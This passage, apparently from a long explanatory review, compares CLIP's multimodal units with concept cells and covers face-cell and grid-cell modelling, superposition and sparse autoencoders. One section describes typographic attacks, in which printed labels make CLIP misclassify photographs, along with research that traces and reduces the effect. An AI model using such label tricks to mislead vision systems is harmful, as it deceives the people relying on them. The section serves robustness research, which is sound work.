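OpenAI's researchers also found no unit for San Francisco, although CLIP could often recognise the city in their own photographs, sometimes down to the neighbourhood. They couldn't break the city's representation down into parts such as "California" and "city" either. They suspect that a direction across many units, or something more complicated, carries the information.

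If no unit responds more strongly to San Francisco than to anything else, this layer of CLIP isn't localist by Page's definition, however selective the Trump unit is.

### Unit and cell point by point

Neuroscientists still cite these units. *Letting the neural code speak* (2026), a study of visual neurons in monkeys, calls them "a striking artificial analogue" for the idea that a single element can carry meaning across pictures and text. The likeness is much closer on some points than on others:

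| Point | Multimodal unit in CLIP | Concept cell |
|---|---|---|
| Range of stimuli tested | Up to millions of images, plus thousands of printed words | About 90 pictures in a typical session, with names in some experiments |
| Meaning of "multimodal" | Photographs, drawings and written words, all received as pixels | Pictures and written names; for some cells also spoken names or smells |
| Associations | Weaker responses to people and things that go together on the web | Responses to some other people, through the patient's experience or shared looks |
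| Baseline activity | A number that can be negative until the network sets it to zero | Often very low: 0.02 spikes in 700 milliseconds for the Aniston neuron |
| How it learns the response | Training on 400 million pairs, after which the weights stay fixed | Experience, with changes after as little as one viewing |
| Role in memory | None from one image to the next | Fires during recall and seems to take part in forming memories |
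| Elements per subject | Often one, and for most people none | Probably many thousands |
| Tests of causal role | Researchers can change one unit and measure the output | None that silenced the cells for one person |

Unit 244 is multimodal in that it responds to both photographs and printed names. Both reach CLIP as pixels, just as both reached the people in the 2005 experiment through their eyes. Later recordings found neurons that responded to other senses as well as vision. One fired to Oprah Winfrey's spoken name. *Single-neuron representations of odours in the human brain* describes another in the piriform cortex, an area that processes smells. This neuron responded to the smell of liquorice, a picture of it and the written word, and also to the smell of anise, an ingredient of liquorice sweets.

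CLIP's image network has no input for sound or smell. Goh and colleagues suggest that the match between images and captions might be the counterpart of hearing a name, but they find it less interesting because CLIP is trained to produce that match. A separate network with its own units processes the captions, so no unit in CLIP receives both an image and a caption.

CLIP's associations come from what many people have posted online. OpenAI lists an immigration unit that responds to Latin America and a Middle East unit that is associated with terrorism. A concept cell's associations can depend on one person's life and form quickly. For example, one composite picture linked a patient's relative with the Eiffel Tower. Further training could add the same association to CLIP, but just showing it the picture would not, because its weights are fixed and it processes each image independently.

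Concept cells can fire when a person recalls someone with no picture on the screen, whereas unit 244 is active only when CLIP is processing an image. This difference matters because the leading account of concept cells is about memory. Goh and colleagues quote Quian Quiroga describing the cells as the end of a transformation from visual shapes to conceptual information, and they note that they left out his words about memory as less relevant to their work. That is reasonable for a study of an image network, but it means their comparison covers how the cells respond to pictures and leaves out most of what neuroscientists think the cells do.

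The number of cells or units per concept also differs greatly. Quanta Magazine's *Concept Cells Help Your Brain Abstract Information and Build Memories* (2025) estimates that perhaps millions of cells represent an idea such as "bank", and the sampling arithmetic also implies large groups. CLIP may have one Trump unit among 2,560. If a patient lost one Aniston neuron, thousands of others would probably serve the same function, but CLIP may have no close substitute for its Trump unit.

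### What a unit does to the output

Researchers can test a unit's effect directly by changing its activation. Goh and colleagues did this for emotions, many of which have no unit of their own. They first calculated which units would push the output towards a caption such as "I feel bored", and found a combination of units for "relaxed" and "grumpy". To check these calculations, they ran a blank image through the network and raised the activation of the most important unit, and the score for the emotion word went up. This shows that the unit can influence how well an image matches a caption, but showing that the unit is necessary would require removing it and testing the captions it supports.

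Bu and Gandelsman studied how units in larger models of the same family affect the output. After the last convolutional layer, activity passes through an attention layer with many parallel parts, called heads. A unit can affect the output differently through each head.

The researchers replaced each unit's contribution with its best approximation along a single direction, which lowered accuracy on ImageNet from 70.7% to 66.9%. When they did the same for each combination of unit and attention head, accuracy did not fall. One unit can therefore shift the output in several directions, depending on the image. For example, unit 624 responds to butterflies in general, but its contribution through one head was strongest for butterfly patterns on clothing.

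The images that activate a unit can also be a poor guide to what it adds to the output. The top images for unit 2384 showed routers, but when Bu and Gandelsman described the unit's main output direction in words, "kobe" and "redmond" were near the top of the list. "Routers" ranked first only when they looked at the unit's path through one attention head. Neuroscientists face the same problem with concept cells, because an electrode records when a cell fires but not how its spikes affect the cells that receive them.

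Other versions of CLIP use a transformer to process images, and their units seem to match single concepts less neatly. *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP* (Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt, 2024) traced each unit's effect on the output through the later attention layers. The effect was significant for fewer than 2% of images, so the units were selective in that sense. But a unit often combined unrelated things, such as ships and cars, and the paper used these combinations to generate images that CLIP misclassified. The finding that 76% of units in the 2021 sample were interpretable may therefore depend on the type of network, or on judging units by what activates them rather than by their effect on the output.

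Arias, Baldrich and Vanrell (2025), in *Color in Visual-Language Models*, looked for units that respond to a colour whether it appears as a written word, as the colour of the letters or as the background. They found some, mostly in earlier layers than other multimodal units. Units selective for text were more common, especially deep in the network.

### When a label overrides the picture

A unit that responds to a subject's picture and name might represent the subject, or it might respond to any cue that usually goes with the subject. Pictures with the wrong label printed on them help separate these possibilities. When Goh and colleagues printed "iPod" eight times over a photograph of a meerkat, CLIP gave "iPod" a probability of 95.5% and "meerkat" 0.2%. They call this a typographic attack.

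They then added labels to 1,000 ordinary photographs and counted how often CLIP's top answer became the class they were aiming for. Printing "trash" made CLIP classify 95.4% of the photographs as waste containers, and printing "shark" made it classify 62.2% as great white sharks. The text changed only about 8% of each image's pixels. One of the attacks came directly from studying the "finance" unit. According to OpenAI, this unit responds to piggy banks and to a row of dollar signs, and printing dollar signs over a photograph of a dog could make CLIP classify it as a piggy bank.

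These answers are hardly mistakes by the standard CLIP was trained on, which is matching images with their captions. A picture on the internet with "iPod" printed on it eight times probably has a caption about iPods. The finance unit also behaves consistently if it stands for the topic of money. It causes an error only when someone uses CLIP to decide which object is in front of the camera. These units therefore seem to track topics by adding up the cues that go with them.

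A concept cell might respond to a misleading label too. The Halle Berry neuron fired to her printed name alone, so it could well fire to a photograph of a stranger with her name across it. But the patient could say that the picture shows a stranger with the wrong name. Researchers could test this by putting a cell's preferred name on photographs of other people and asking patients whom they saw. The experiment with blended faces of Clinton and Bush suggests that firing would depend partly on how the patient interpreted the picture.

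CLIP's response to a name can depend on its spelling as well as its meaning. One polysemantic unit responds to Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip. Goh and colleagues also compared the layer's activity for different printed words. The nearest neighbours of "France" included "French" and "Paris", which are related in meaning, but also "Francis" and "Pairs", which only look similar. For "Jesus", the neighbours included "Christ", "God" and "Bible". A "positivity" unit responded to "thank you" in four languages, which spelling alone could hardly explain.

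In the Stroop task, a standard psychology test, people name the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour, such as "red" in blue ink. They are slower and make more errors than when the word and ink match. Teker, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision–Language Models*, gave CLIP 90 such images. It identified the written word 97.8% of the time but the ink colour about 20% of the time. When they scrambled the letters into a nonsense word, about 78% of its answers matched the ink. CLIP can therefore detect the colour, but a readable colour word usually overrides it.

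Arias and colleagues found the same bias with a larger set of images. CLIP chose the written colour in 81% of cases and the ink colour in 17%. They then added coloured backgrounds and tried statements about either the font colour or the background colour. The answers were almost identical for both kinds of statement, with CLIP choosing the written word about 60% of the time and the background about 38%. This suggests that CLIP partly fails to process the question. A person doing the Stroop task understands the question and has to suppress the word, whereas CLIP mostly seems to choose the colour that best fits the whole picture.

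Models that generate answers can sometimes follow the instruction. Teker and colleagues found that Qwen2-VL, an open model from 2024, named the ink color in 24% to 97% of cases, depending on how the question was worded. Misleading labels still affect many such models. *Not What You Asked For* (2026) cites a benchmark of 99 vision-language models in which labels lowered accuracy by 26% on average.

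CLIP appears to process written words and objects partly separately. Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Dyslexify*, put false labels on photographs and measured how well the object and the label could be decoded from each layer of transformer versions of CLIP. Information about the object built up gradually, while information about the label appeared abruptly in the second half of the network. A small set of attention heads, at most about a tenth of the total, carried most of the label's influence. Switching off these heads improved accuracy on labelled pictures by up to 22 percentage points and reduced it on ordinary ones by less than one point. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization*, used a different method and also traced the errors to particular heads. They reduced the errors by changing what those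 heads attend to.

If the older models that contain unit 244 are organised in a similar way, the unit may receive separate inputs for the word "spider" and for a picture of a spider, and add them together. Concept cells could also combine separate inputs for faces and names. The typographic errors would then show less about how the unit combines its inputs than about CLIP's lack of any later step that checks whether the name belongs to the thing in the picture.

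### A test with hippocampal fMRI

Some researchers have compared the whole CLIP network, rather than single units, with the brain. In *Multimodal neural networks better explain multivoxel patterns in the hippocampus*, Choksi, VanRullen and colleagues (2022) asked whether networks trained on both images and text predict hippocampal activity better than networks trained on only one of them. They used existing functional MRI (fMRI) recordings, which track changes in blood flow, from five people who had each seen 50 photographs 35 times.

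A network's units can't be matched one to one with a brain scan, so the researchers compared which photographs produced similar activity in each. For every pair of photographs, they calculated how different the two patterns of brain activity were, which gives 1,225 differences for 50 photographs. They did the same for each network's activity, then measured how well the two sets of differences correlated. The correlation is high if the pairs that produce similar activity in the hippocampus are also the pairs that produce similar activity in the network.

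Most of the hippocampus contributed no usable signal. When the researchers included all of it, the five people's patterns did not agree at all. They therefore kept only the 30 voxels (small cubes of tissue) with the strongest responses, where agreement between people was highest.

In those voxels, the multimodal networks as a group matched the brain significantly better than the image-only or text-only networks, and as well as the agreement between the five people allowed. But the difference between CLIP and ResNet, a comparable image-only network, was not significant. The group comparison includes more networks but still only five brains. The multimodal group also did significantly better in the fusiform region, part of the visual system, so its advantage wasn't specific to the region where concept cells are found. All the stimuli were photographs of objects, so the experiment didn't test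 whether the hippocampus links a picture to a name.

Choksi and colleagues say that fMRI can't identify individual concept cells. Suppose a voxel contains 500,000 neurons and each photograph activates a random 0.54% of them, the estimate from the single-cell recordings. Then about 2,700 cells would respond to any photograph, and that number would vary by chance by only about 50, or 2%, between photographs. The voxel's total response would be almost the same for every photograph, even if each cell were perfectly selective. The pattern the networks matched therefore probably came largely from something other than scattered concept cells.

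The networks in this study also differed in their training data, which could explain some of the multimodal advantage. Subramaniam, Conwell and colleagues (2024) controlled for this in *Revealing Vision-Language Integration in the Brain with Multimodal Networks*. They recorded from electrodes in seven young epilepsy patients who were watching films. Their tests included comparing two networks with the same design and training images, only one of which was also trained on captions. Across their tests, multimodal networks predicted the activity better at an average of 141 of the 1,090 recording sites. The electrodes measured field potentials, which sum the activity of many cells around the tip, so these recordings can't be used to match a unit with a neuron either.

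## Units matched directly to recorded brain cells

To match a unit with a neuron, researchers need recordings of single cells and a set of stimuli that both the network and the animal received. They then check whether any unit's responses rise and fall with the neuron's. Researchers have compared units with face-responsive cells in monkeys. They have also trained networks to track position and compared the units with grid cells, which fire at regularly spaced places as an animal moves around. Both lines of work found close resemblances, but the grid cell work led to a dispute over whether the researchers had built the resemblance in.

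### One matching unit or a weighted mix

Most comparisons of networks with brains do not look for a single matching unit. They use regression, which predicts a neuron's response as a weighted sum of the responses of many units. Suppose an experimenter shows four faces to one neuron and three units (the numbers are invented):

| Element | Face A | Face B | Face C | Face D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
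| Unit P | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Unit Q | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Unit R | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Regression predicts the neuron perfectly because 4 × (P + Q − R) equals its response to every face. But the neuron responds to one face and each unit to two, and unit R doesn't respond to face A at all. The best correlation between the neuron and any single unit is 0.58. The regression shows that the three units together carry the information needed to pick out face A, which is a much weaker claim than that any one of them resembles the neuron.

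Researchers usually test the weights on stimuli held out from the fitting. This guards against fitting noise, but a mix of dissimilar units can still pass. Comparing which pairs of stimuli produce similar activity, as in the hippocampal fMRI test of CLIP, has the same limitation. Khosla and Williams (2023), in *Soft Matching Distance*, point out that many different sets of single-cell responses produce the same pattern of similarities.

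One method compares individual neurons and units by pairing each neuron with one unit and choosing the pairing with the smallest total difference. If one side has more elements, the method divides each element's share among several partners. Matching every neuron to its most similar unit would be simpler, but it favours large networks, which are likely to contain something similar to almost any cell. In one example, two networks that have nothing in common both match a larger third network perfectly.

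### Face cells and a network that separates factors

Higgins, Chang and colleagues (2021), in *Unsupervised deep learning identifies semantic disentanglement in single inferotemporal face patch neurons*, compared single artificial units with 159 neurons from AM, a face-selective area in the visual cortex of macaques. The recordings came from an earlier study in which two monkeys viewed 2,100 photographs of faces, each shown three to five times for 150 milliseconds at a time. They included only neurons that responded at least about twice as strongly to faces as to other things.

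The network was a beta-variational autoencoder (β-VAE). Its first half compresses a picture into at most 50 numbers, one for each of the units that the researchers compared with neurons. Its second half rebuilds the picture from those numbers. Training raises the value of

reconstruction quality − β × penalty

The penalty grows as the units' values for a given picture move away from a fixed random distribution in which all the units are independent. Every unit that carries information about the picture adds to the penalty. With a large β, the network tends to use few units and give each one a separate factor of variation. When Higgins and colleagues changed the value of one unit and held the others fixed, the rebuilt face might look older or start to smile.

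Three hundred people labelled what each of 11 such units changed, choosing from 17 options. On average, 32% chose the most popular label, compared with about 12% expected by chance. Agreement ranged from 11% for the least clear unit to 71% for the clearest, so some units had no obvious label.

The researchers then calculated an alignment score. For each neuron, they ran a regression that sets most weights to zero and measured how concentrated the remaining weights were. With ten units, a neuron that depends on one unit scores 1, a neuron that depends equally on two scores 1 − log₁₀ 2, or 0.70, and a neuron that depends equally on all ten scores 0. The overall score is an average that counts neurons with larger total weights more heavily, so a neuron that no unit can predict hardly affects it. A network could therefore score well while leaving many neurons unexplained.

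To see how high a score was possible, Higgins and colleagues drew random subsets of 10 to 50 neurons and scored them against all 159, as if each subset were a network. The subsets scored below 1 because many neurons had similar preferences. By this measure, the β-VAE's units matched the neurons about as well as these small subsets did, with no significant difference in scores (p = 0.43).

The researchers also replaced the real neurons with random weighted averages of them. Alignment fell sharply, almost to the level of random units. The results of regression on the whole population would hardly change, because the averages preserve most of the information. The match therefore depended on what individual cells responded to.

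None of the alternatives aligned as well:

- An ordinary autoencoder and an ordinary VAE shared the β-VAE's architecture and training pictures, but not its strong penalty.
- Two standard statistical methods, principal and independent component analysis, extracted factors from the same pictures.
- One classifier had the same encoder and learned to tell the 2,100 faces apart. Another, VGG-Face, had learned to recognise 2,622 people from almost a million photographs.
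- The active appearance model was a description of faces based on 80 landmarks that people had marked on each photograph. It had been the best account of these cells.

Across 400 β-VAEs with different settings and random starting weights, networks that separated the factors better also aligned more closely with the neurons (r = 0.96). The measure of separation used no neural data. The researchers are therefore unlikely to have found just one lucky network among many, although they excluded networks that shared little information with the neurons.

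The β-VAE still left much of the neurons' activity unexplained. For only about 10% of the neurons did a single unit explain more than half as much of the variation as all 50 dimensions of the active appearance model together. Higgins and colleagues say that the factors their network found cannot describe faces fully, which they attribute to the small training set. The photographs were all grey and cropped, and all were taken from the front, so the experiment could not show whether a unit and its matching neuron would still respond similarly to a face in profile.

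In a further test, they paired each unit with a different neuron and used 12 neurons to reconstruct 62 faces that were not in the network's training data. An ordinary VAE needed 27 neurons to produce reconstructions that people rated about equally good. Soulos and Isik (2024), in *Disentangled deep generative models reveal coding principles*, later used a similar network to predict human brain scans, but scans can't show whether a unit matches a single neuron.

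The researchers trained the β-VAE only to reconstruct pictures, not to imitate neurons. However, earlier recordings had already suggested that these face cells each follow a single dimension of variation, and the researchers chose a kind of network whose units tend to do the same. Their result is good evidence that some face cells and some units separate faces into similar factors. It is weaker evidence that the brain learns those factors through an objective like the β-VAE's, since a different learning rule could produce the same factors.

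### Grid cells in networks that track position

Grid cells lie in the entorhinal cortex. Each fires when the animal reaches any point of a hexagonal lattice covering the floor. The cells form modules, and within a module all the lattices have the same spacing and orientation but are shifted relative to each other. A rodent has a handful of modules, and the spacing typically grows by a factor of about 1.4 from one to the next.

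The cells seem to support path integration, or tracking one's position by adding up one's movements. Dorrell and Whittington (2026), in *If Grid Cells Are the Answer, What Is the Question?*, explain why shifted lattices would help. If one cell in a module is active and the animal steps north, the next cell to fire should be the one whose lattice lies one step further north, wherever the animal is in the room. Dorrell and Whittington also cite a mouse experiment in which removing NMDA receptors from the region disrupted grid cells and impaired path integration but left other spatial cells intact.

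In 2018, two groups reported grid-like units in networks trained on this task. Cueva and Wei (2018), in *Emergence of grid-like representations by training recurrent neural networks*, gave recurrent networks a simulated animal's velocity and trained them to output its position. Some units were active at regularly spaced places, and others near the walls or in parallel bands. Neuroscientists have reported cells with all three patterns. However, the regularly spaced places often formed a square lattice, whereas those of real grid cells form a hexagonal one.

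Andrea Banino and colleagues at DeepMind published the other result in *Vector-based navigation using grid-like representations in artificial agents*. Their network had to output the activity of simulated place cells, each of which fires at a particular location. Its grid-like units were in a layer between the recurrent part and this output, and training switched off a random half of that layer at each step. Banino and colleagues concluded that grid-like representations "emerge in a generic network trained to path integrate".

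The usual measure of how grid-like a unit is, the grid score, reflects how closely the unit's map of activity matches itself after a turn of 60 degrees. In *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells*, Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2023) found that Banino's units scored no higher than smoothed random noise. They obtained much more regular hexagons from a simpler recurrent network by preventing its units from having negative activity and by giving its simulated place cells an inhibitory surround, a ring of negative activity around the spot where the cell was most active.

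### What 11,000 networks showed

In *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*, Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022) tested whether path integration caused the hexagons. They trained more than 11,000 networks, varying the architecture, the training method and what the network had to output. A network passed the task if it located the simulated animal to within 10 centimetres in a 2.2-metre square room. A network counted as possibly having grid cells if even one unit had a high grid score.

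Most of the networks learned the task, but few had a single grid-like unit. Whether they did depended mainly on the required output:

| Required output | Grid-like units |
|---|---|
| Position as coordinates | No |
| Place cells with a simple bump of activity | No better than smoothed noise |
| Bump minus a wider bump | Very rarely, even with settings that theory favours |
| Bump minus a wider bump, each rescaled across all the place cells | Yes, if the width was right |
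| The same, but with varied widths and several bumps per cell | No |

The types in the third and fourth rows both produce an inhibitory surround. In a dense search of the third type, one of 1,086 runs scored as well as the fourth type, and two runs with the same settings but different random starting weights did not. Schaeffer and colleagues also report that several earlier papers described the third type when their code used the fourth.

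The success rate across these networks depends on which settings the researchers tried. They concentrated on settings close to those that had produced grids before, which should have raised the rate. The rate therefore doesn't measure how likely grid cells would be to evolve.

The mathematics of the target explains much of the table. Any pattern of activity is a sum of waves of different frequencies, and training favours the waves that are strongest in the required output. For a bump of width 1 minus a bump of width 2 and half the height, the strength of a wave with frequency *k* along one dimension is

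S(k) = e^(−k²/2) − e^(−2k²)

This is 0 at *k* = 0, rises to a maximum of about 0.47 near *k* = 0.96 and then falls. The output is therefore strongest for a pattern that repeats about every 6.5 bump widths (2π / 0.96). A simple bump has only the first term, which is largest at *k* = 0, where the pattern is uniform. If the two bumps have equal heights, the second term doubles. The difference at *k* = 0 is then −1, larger in size than at any other frequency, so the output is strongest for a uniform pattern, as with a simple bump.

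In two dimensions, waves of the favoured frequency can run in any direction. Two waves at right angles make a square lattice with values from −2 to 2, and three waves at 60 degrees to each other make a hexagonal lattice with values from −1.5 to 3. The hexagonal lattice therefore needs a smaller constant added than the square one to keep it from going negative, which is one explanation for why Sorscher and colleagues found hexagons after they ruled out negative activity.

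This explanation doesn't involve movement. Sorscher and colleagues themselves obtained hexagons from a network that received place-cell activity and did no path integration. Bump width also sets the lattice spacing, so the researchers chose the spacing when they chose the width. Real place cells have fields of varied sizes and lack the inhibitory surround. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that these models would almost certainly not have predicted grid cells if nobody had already known about them.

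### The reply and a partial settlement

Sorscher and colleagues replied in 2022. *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators* (Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues, 2023) quotes the reply at length and argues against it. According to that paper, Sorscher's group took the criticism as an accusation of undisclosed fine-tuning and answered that their theory already explained when grids should and should not appear. They also said that the grids were stable when the bump width changed, and that, with the right settings, simple bumps could produce lattices. They released code to support the last point.

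Schaeffer and colleagues answered that the stability test covered only widths from 11 to 13 centimetres, whereas theirs covered 8 to 20. When they repeated their test with networks as large as those in the reply, the grids were still sensitive to the width. The new code produced lattices from simple bumps, but the lattices were square, and the code used a more complicated network similar to Banino's. When Schaeffer and colleagues randomly switched off units less often, the lattices vanished, although the network still tracked position well.

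Part of this dispute is about presentation. Schaeffer and colleagues object that the 2023 paper by Sorscher's group credits path integration in its highlights and summary and leaves out the centre-surround output. They are right, but the paper's "In brief" statement and discussion both name that output as a condition. The two groups agree that training on path integration alone is not enough to produce hexagonal grids.

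Dorrell and Whittington, who have their own theory, consider the sensitivity to settings a minor objection, since the brain could simply use the right ones, and the unrealistic place cells a more serious one. They argue that path integration matters because it aligns the lattices. Models that only encode position can produce hexagons, but their lattices fall into two groups, turned 30 degrees from each other. In models that also update position from movement, all the lattices have the same orientation, as in a real module.

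This property makes the simple updating rule possible. But it is a poor choice for a code that only has to distinguish places, because two places that produce the same response in one cell then produce the same response in every cell in the module. The shared orientation is therefore better evidence of a common solution than the hexagons are. Without researchers specifying them, several modules appear only if the model also gains nothing from further separating places it can already tell apart. Dorrell and Whittington know of only two models in which this happens, their own and one by Schaeffer's group.

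A network can reproduce the correct pattern of activity through a different mechanism. In rodents, some cells respond to a combination of grid position and direction of travel, and their connections appear to shift the activity as the animal moves. No trained network has reproduced this mechanism. Two studies that Dorrell and Whittington review found that band-like units did the path integration in such networks, and that the grid-like units weren't needed for it. Sorscher and colleagues concluded the opposite about their own network, because removing the most grid-like units impaired navigation much more than removing the least grid-like ones.

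Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete point out that different objectives can have the same best solution, so a matching pattern does not identify the brain's objective. One objective can also have many good solutions, so a network with the right objective may still not match. *Convex Efficient Coding* (2026) addresses this second problem by identifying conditions under which every optimal network must have the same single-unit responses. For example, a penalty on activity would silence units that have no effect on the network's output and could otherwise respond to anything. A match between a unit and a neuron is more informative under such conditions, because the task and the constraints leave few alternatives.

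### High prediction scores from noise

Research on grid cells also shows clearly that a model can get a high regression score even when its units are not grid-like. Sorscher and colleagues used several sets of simulated maps to predict the firing maps of 778 neurons from the entorhinal cortex of rats. As an upper limit, they measured how well neurons in one animal predicted those in another. Their own network came close to that limit. Banino's network did about equally well, although its best units were no more grid-like than noise.

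They then generated random maps that matched the real recordings only in their average and correlations. These maps predicted the recorded neurons about as well as another rat's neurons did. A set of perfect hexagonal grids did worse, because many cells in this region are not grid cells. A near-perfect score therefore can't show that a network contains grid cells, or that it computes anything.

Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete had suspected something similar about a 2021 study in which path-integrating networks predicted neurons in mice almost as well as other mice did. They estimated how many independent directions each network's activity varied in, using the participation ratio:

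(sum of the variances)² / (sum of the squared variances)

The ratio is 10 for ten directions with equal variance, but 1.2 for two directions with variances of 9 and 1. Networks with higher ratios had higher prediction scores, perhaps because the regression had more varied predictors to combine. This evidence was described as preliminary, but two other groups found the same relationship in macaque vision and human hearing.

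A model's success in predicting brain activity can be misleading about what shapes that activity. *Monkey See, Model Knew* (2025) compared how well image models, language models and models trained on both predicted activity in the visual cortex of four people and six macaques that had seen the same 1,000 pictures. The results were markedly similar in the two species, although macaques have no language. This casts doubt on some researchers' view that language models' success in predicting human visual cortex is a sign that language shapes it.

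Another approach is to run the regression in both directions, predicting neurons from units and units from neurons. In *Reverse Predictivity*, Muzellec and Kar (2025) took networks that explained about half the variance in neurons from the macaque inferior temporal cortex, which includes the face areas, and tried to predict each unit from those neurons. Some units had counterparts in the neural activity and others did not. Predictions between two monkeys worked equally well in both directions, so the imbalance between networks and neurons was not simply a product of the method. A well-predicted unit still didn't have to match any single neuron, because the prediction could combine many.

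In *Beyond One-Way Mapping* (2025), Muzellec and Kar report that the "best" units were also better than the "worst" units at predicting how well people and macaques told objects apart. Similarly, monkey neurons whose responses could be predicted well from other monkeys' neurons were better at predicting human behaviour than those whose responses could not.

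## Whether single units are the right parts to interpret

Comparing a unit to a neuron assumes that both are natural parts of their systems. This is easy to accept for a neuron, which is a physical cell with its own membrane and firing threshold. A unit is a number that a program computes. A layer of 1,000 units produces 1,000 numbers for each input, which researchers treat as a point in a space with one axis per unit. Other sets of axes would describe the same point equally well, so anyone who interprets single units needs a reason to prefer the axes that correspond to units.

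### Rotating the axes of a layer

Suppose a layer has two units and no nonlinear function. For one picture, its activations are (1, 2). A unit in the next layer has weights (3, 1), so it computes 3 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 5. Now change the first layer's weights so that its output rotates by about 37 degrees. The new first unit computes 0.8 times the old first activation minus 0.6 times the old second, and the new second unit computes 0.6 times the old first plus 0.8 times the old second:

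(1, 2) → (0.8 − 1.2, 0.6 + 1.6) = (−0.4, 2.2)

Rotating the next layer's weights in the same way turns (3, 1) into (1.8, 2.6). The result is still −0.4 × 1.8 + 2.2 × 2.6 = 5, and the two versions give the same result for every other picture too. But if the old units responded to redness and roundness, each new unit responds to a mixture of the two.

A ReLU on each unit removes this freedom. It leaves (1, 2) unchanged, so the original network still computes 5, but it turns (−0.4, 2.2) into (0, 2.2), so the rotated network computes 2.2 × 2.6 = 5.72. We can still reorder the units, or double a unit's output and halve the weights applied to it, without changing the network's output, but neither change mixes two units.

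*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) uses the term "privileged basis" for a set of axes that the architecture singles out. The feed-forward units of a transformer have one, and so do the channels of a convolutional network. The residual stream does not, so there is no reason to expect its 300th number to mean anything by itself. A privileged basis makes features more likely to line up with units, but doesn't guarantee it.

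The strength of the incentive seems to depend on the nonlinear function. In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) trained recurrent networks on 11 cognitive tasks. In one task the network had to respond in the direction opposite to a stimulus, and in another it had to report the stronger of two stimuli. They looked for one part of the network that served the first task and another that served the second. They then removed each part in turn and scored how far the damage was limited to the matching task.

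Groups of units scored 0.59 in networks that used softplus, a smooth version of the ReLU, but 0.00 in networks that used tanh, which levels off at −1 and 1. When Saha and colleagues searched for a rotation that separated the tasks, however, the tanh networks scored 0.37, and a less restricted linear transformation raised this to 0.47. So the tasks were at least partly separate in the tanh networks, but not along the axes of single units. Like softplus, tanh acts on each unit separately, so it should also create a privileged basis. The effect may be weak because tanh is almost a straight line for small inputs, where a rotation changes very little.

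Researchers doubted that single units were the right parts to interpret before this vocabulary existed. In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues compared the images that most activated single units with the images that scored highest along random directions in the same layer. The two sets seemed equally meaningful, so the researchers concluded that the information lies in the space as a whole rather than in individual units, though they had looked only at the top-scoring images.

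### Three features in two units

Superposition is a harder problem than rotation because the network represents more features than it has units, so no set of perpendicular axes can give each feature its own. With rotation alone, a researcher who found the right angle would recover one axis for each feature.

The smallest interesting case has three features in two units. Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, use three colours as an example. Place the features at 120 degrees to each other, in the directions (1, 0), (−1/2, √3/2) and (−1/2, −√3/2). The activations are the sum of the directions of all active features. To estimate how strongly a feature is present, the network multiplies the activations by that feature's direction and applies a ReLU:

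| Active features | Activations of the two units | Estimates before the ReLU | Estimates after the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| First only | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| First and second | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When one feature is active, the network reconstructs it perfectly because the ReLU removes the interference with the other two. When two are active, the network outputs the right pair at half strength. When all three are active, its output is the same as when none are. Bowers's recurrent networks had a similar ambiguity when they had to hold several words at once.

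The arrangement therefore works well only if the features are sparse. If each feature is active 5% of the time, independently of the others, two or more are active together in only 0.7% of cases, compared with half of all cases if each is active half the time.

Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to compress lists of features in this way and rebuild them. In one experiment, the networks had two dimensions for five features of unequal importance. A network trained on dense features stored only the two most important. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four features as two opposite pairs. At 90%, it stored all five as a pentagon.

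In those networks the compressed layer had no nonlinear function, so its axes were arbitrary. The researchers also trained a version with a ReLU on each of 40 hidden units to compute the absolute values of 100 features. When features were common, each unit responded to a single feature. As features became rarer, more units became polysemantic, until all of them were. At intermediate levels, many units had a large weight for one feature and small weights for others. The strongest activations of such a unit would suggest that it responded to only one feature, and only its weaker activations would show that it also responded to others. CLIP's Trump unit could be like this.

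Ivanitskiy and colleagues proved limits on how many features, each either on or off, can be active at once while it is still possible to identify which ones are active. With d units and n features, the limit is of the order of d / log n for almost all random combinations, if the features' directions are spread evenly enough. The limit drops to the order of √d if every combination must be identifiable. Ignoring constant factors, 10,000 units could store a million features, with about 720 active at once in typical cases but only about 100 in the worst case.

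These results show that superposition can make units polysemantic, but it isn't the only cause, so a polysemantic unit doesn't prove that the network ran out of space. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) summarises work by Lecomte and colleagues, who found that two features can end up on one unit even when there is room for each to have its own. The random starting weights happen to place both features on the same unit, and training then reinforces the overlap.

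### Replacing units with learned features

Elhage and colleagues suggested that researchers could leave a network as it is and search afterwards for the directions that correspond to its features. Sparse autoencoders became the usual way to do this. Like the β-VAE, a sparse autoencoder learns to rebuild its input, which here is a set of activations from another network. Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026), in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, describe the steps:

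1. Take a vector of activations h from the language model.
2. Multiply it by a matrix of learned weights to get a much longer list of numbers z, one for each candidate feature. Solinsky and Pakhomov used 32 times as many features as h has numbers.
3. Keep the largest few dozen numbers in z and set the rest to zero.
4. Rebuild h as a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by its number in z.
5. Adjust the weights to reduce the squared difference between h and the rebuilt vector.

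The third step is needed because otherwise the autoencoder could copy h into the first part of z. If the autoencoder worked perfectly on the triangle example, it would find all three directions, even though the model has only two units.

The features are often easier to interpret than units. Solinsky and Pakhomov cite a 34-million-feature autoencoder that Anthropic trained on its Claude 3 Sonnet model, in which one feature was often active in passages about the Golden Gate Bridge. But the autoencoder never rebuilds the vector exactly, and the researcher chooses the number of features. Solinsky and Pakhomov say that judging whether the features match the model's own basic concepts is still subjective.

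### Small circuits made of units

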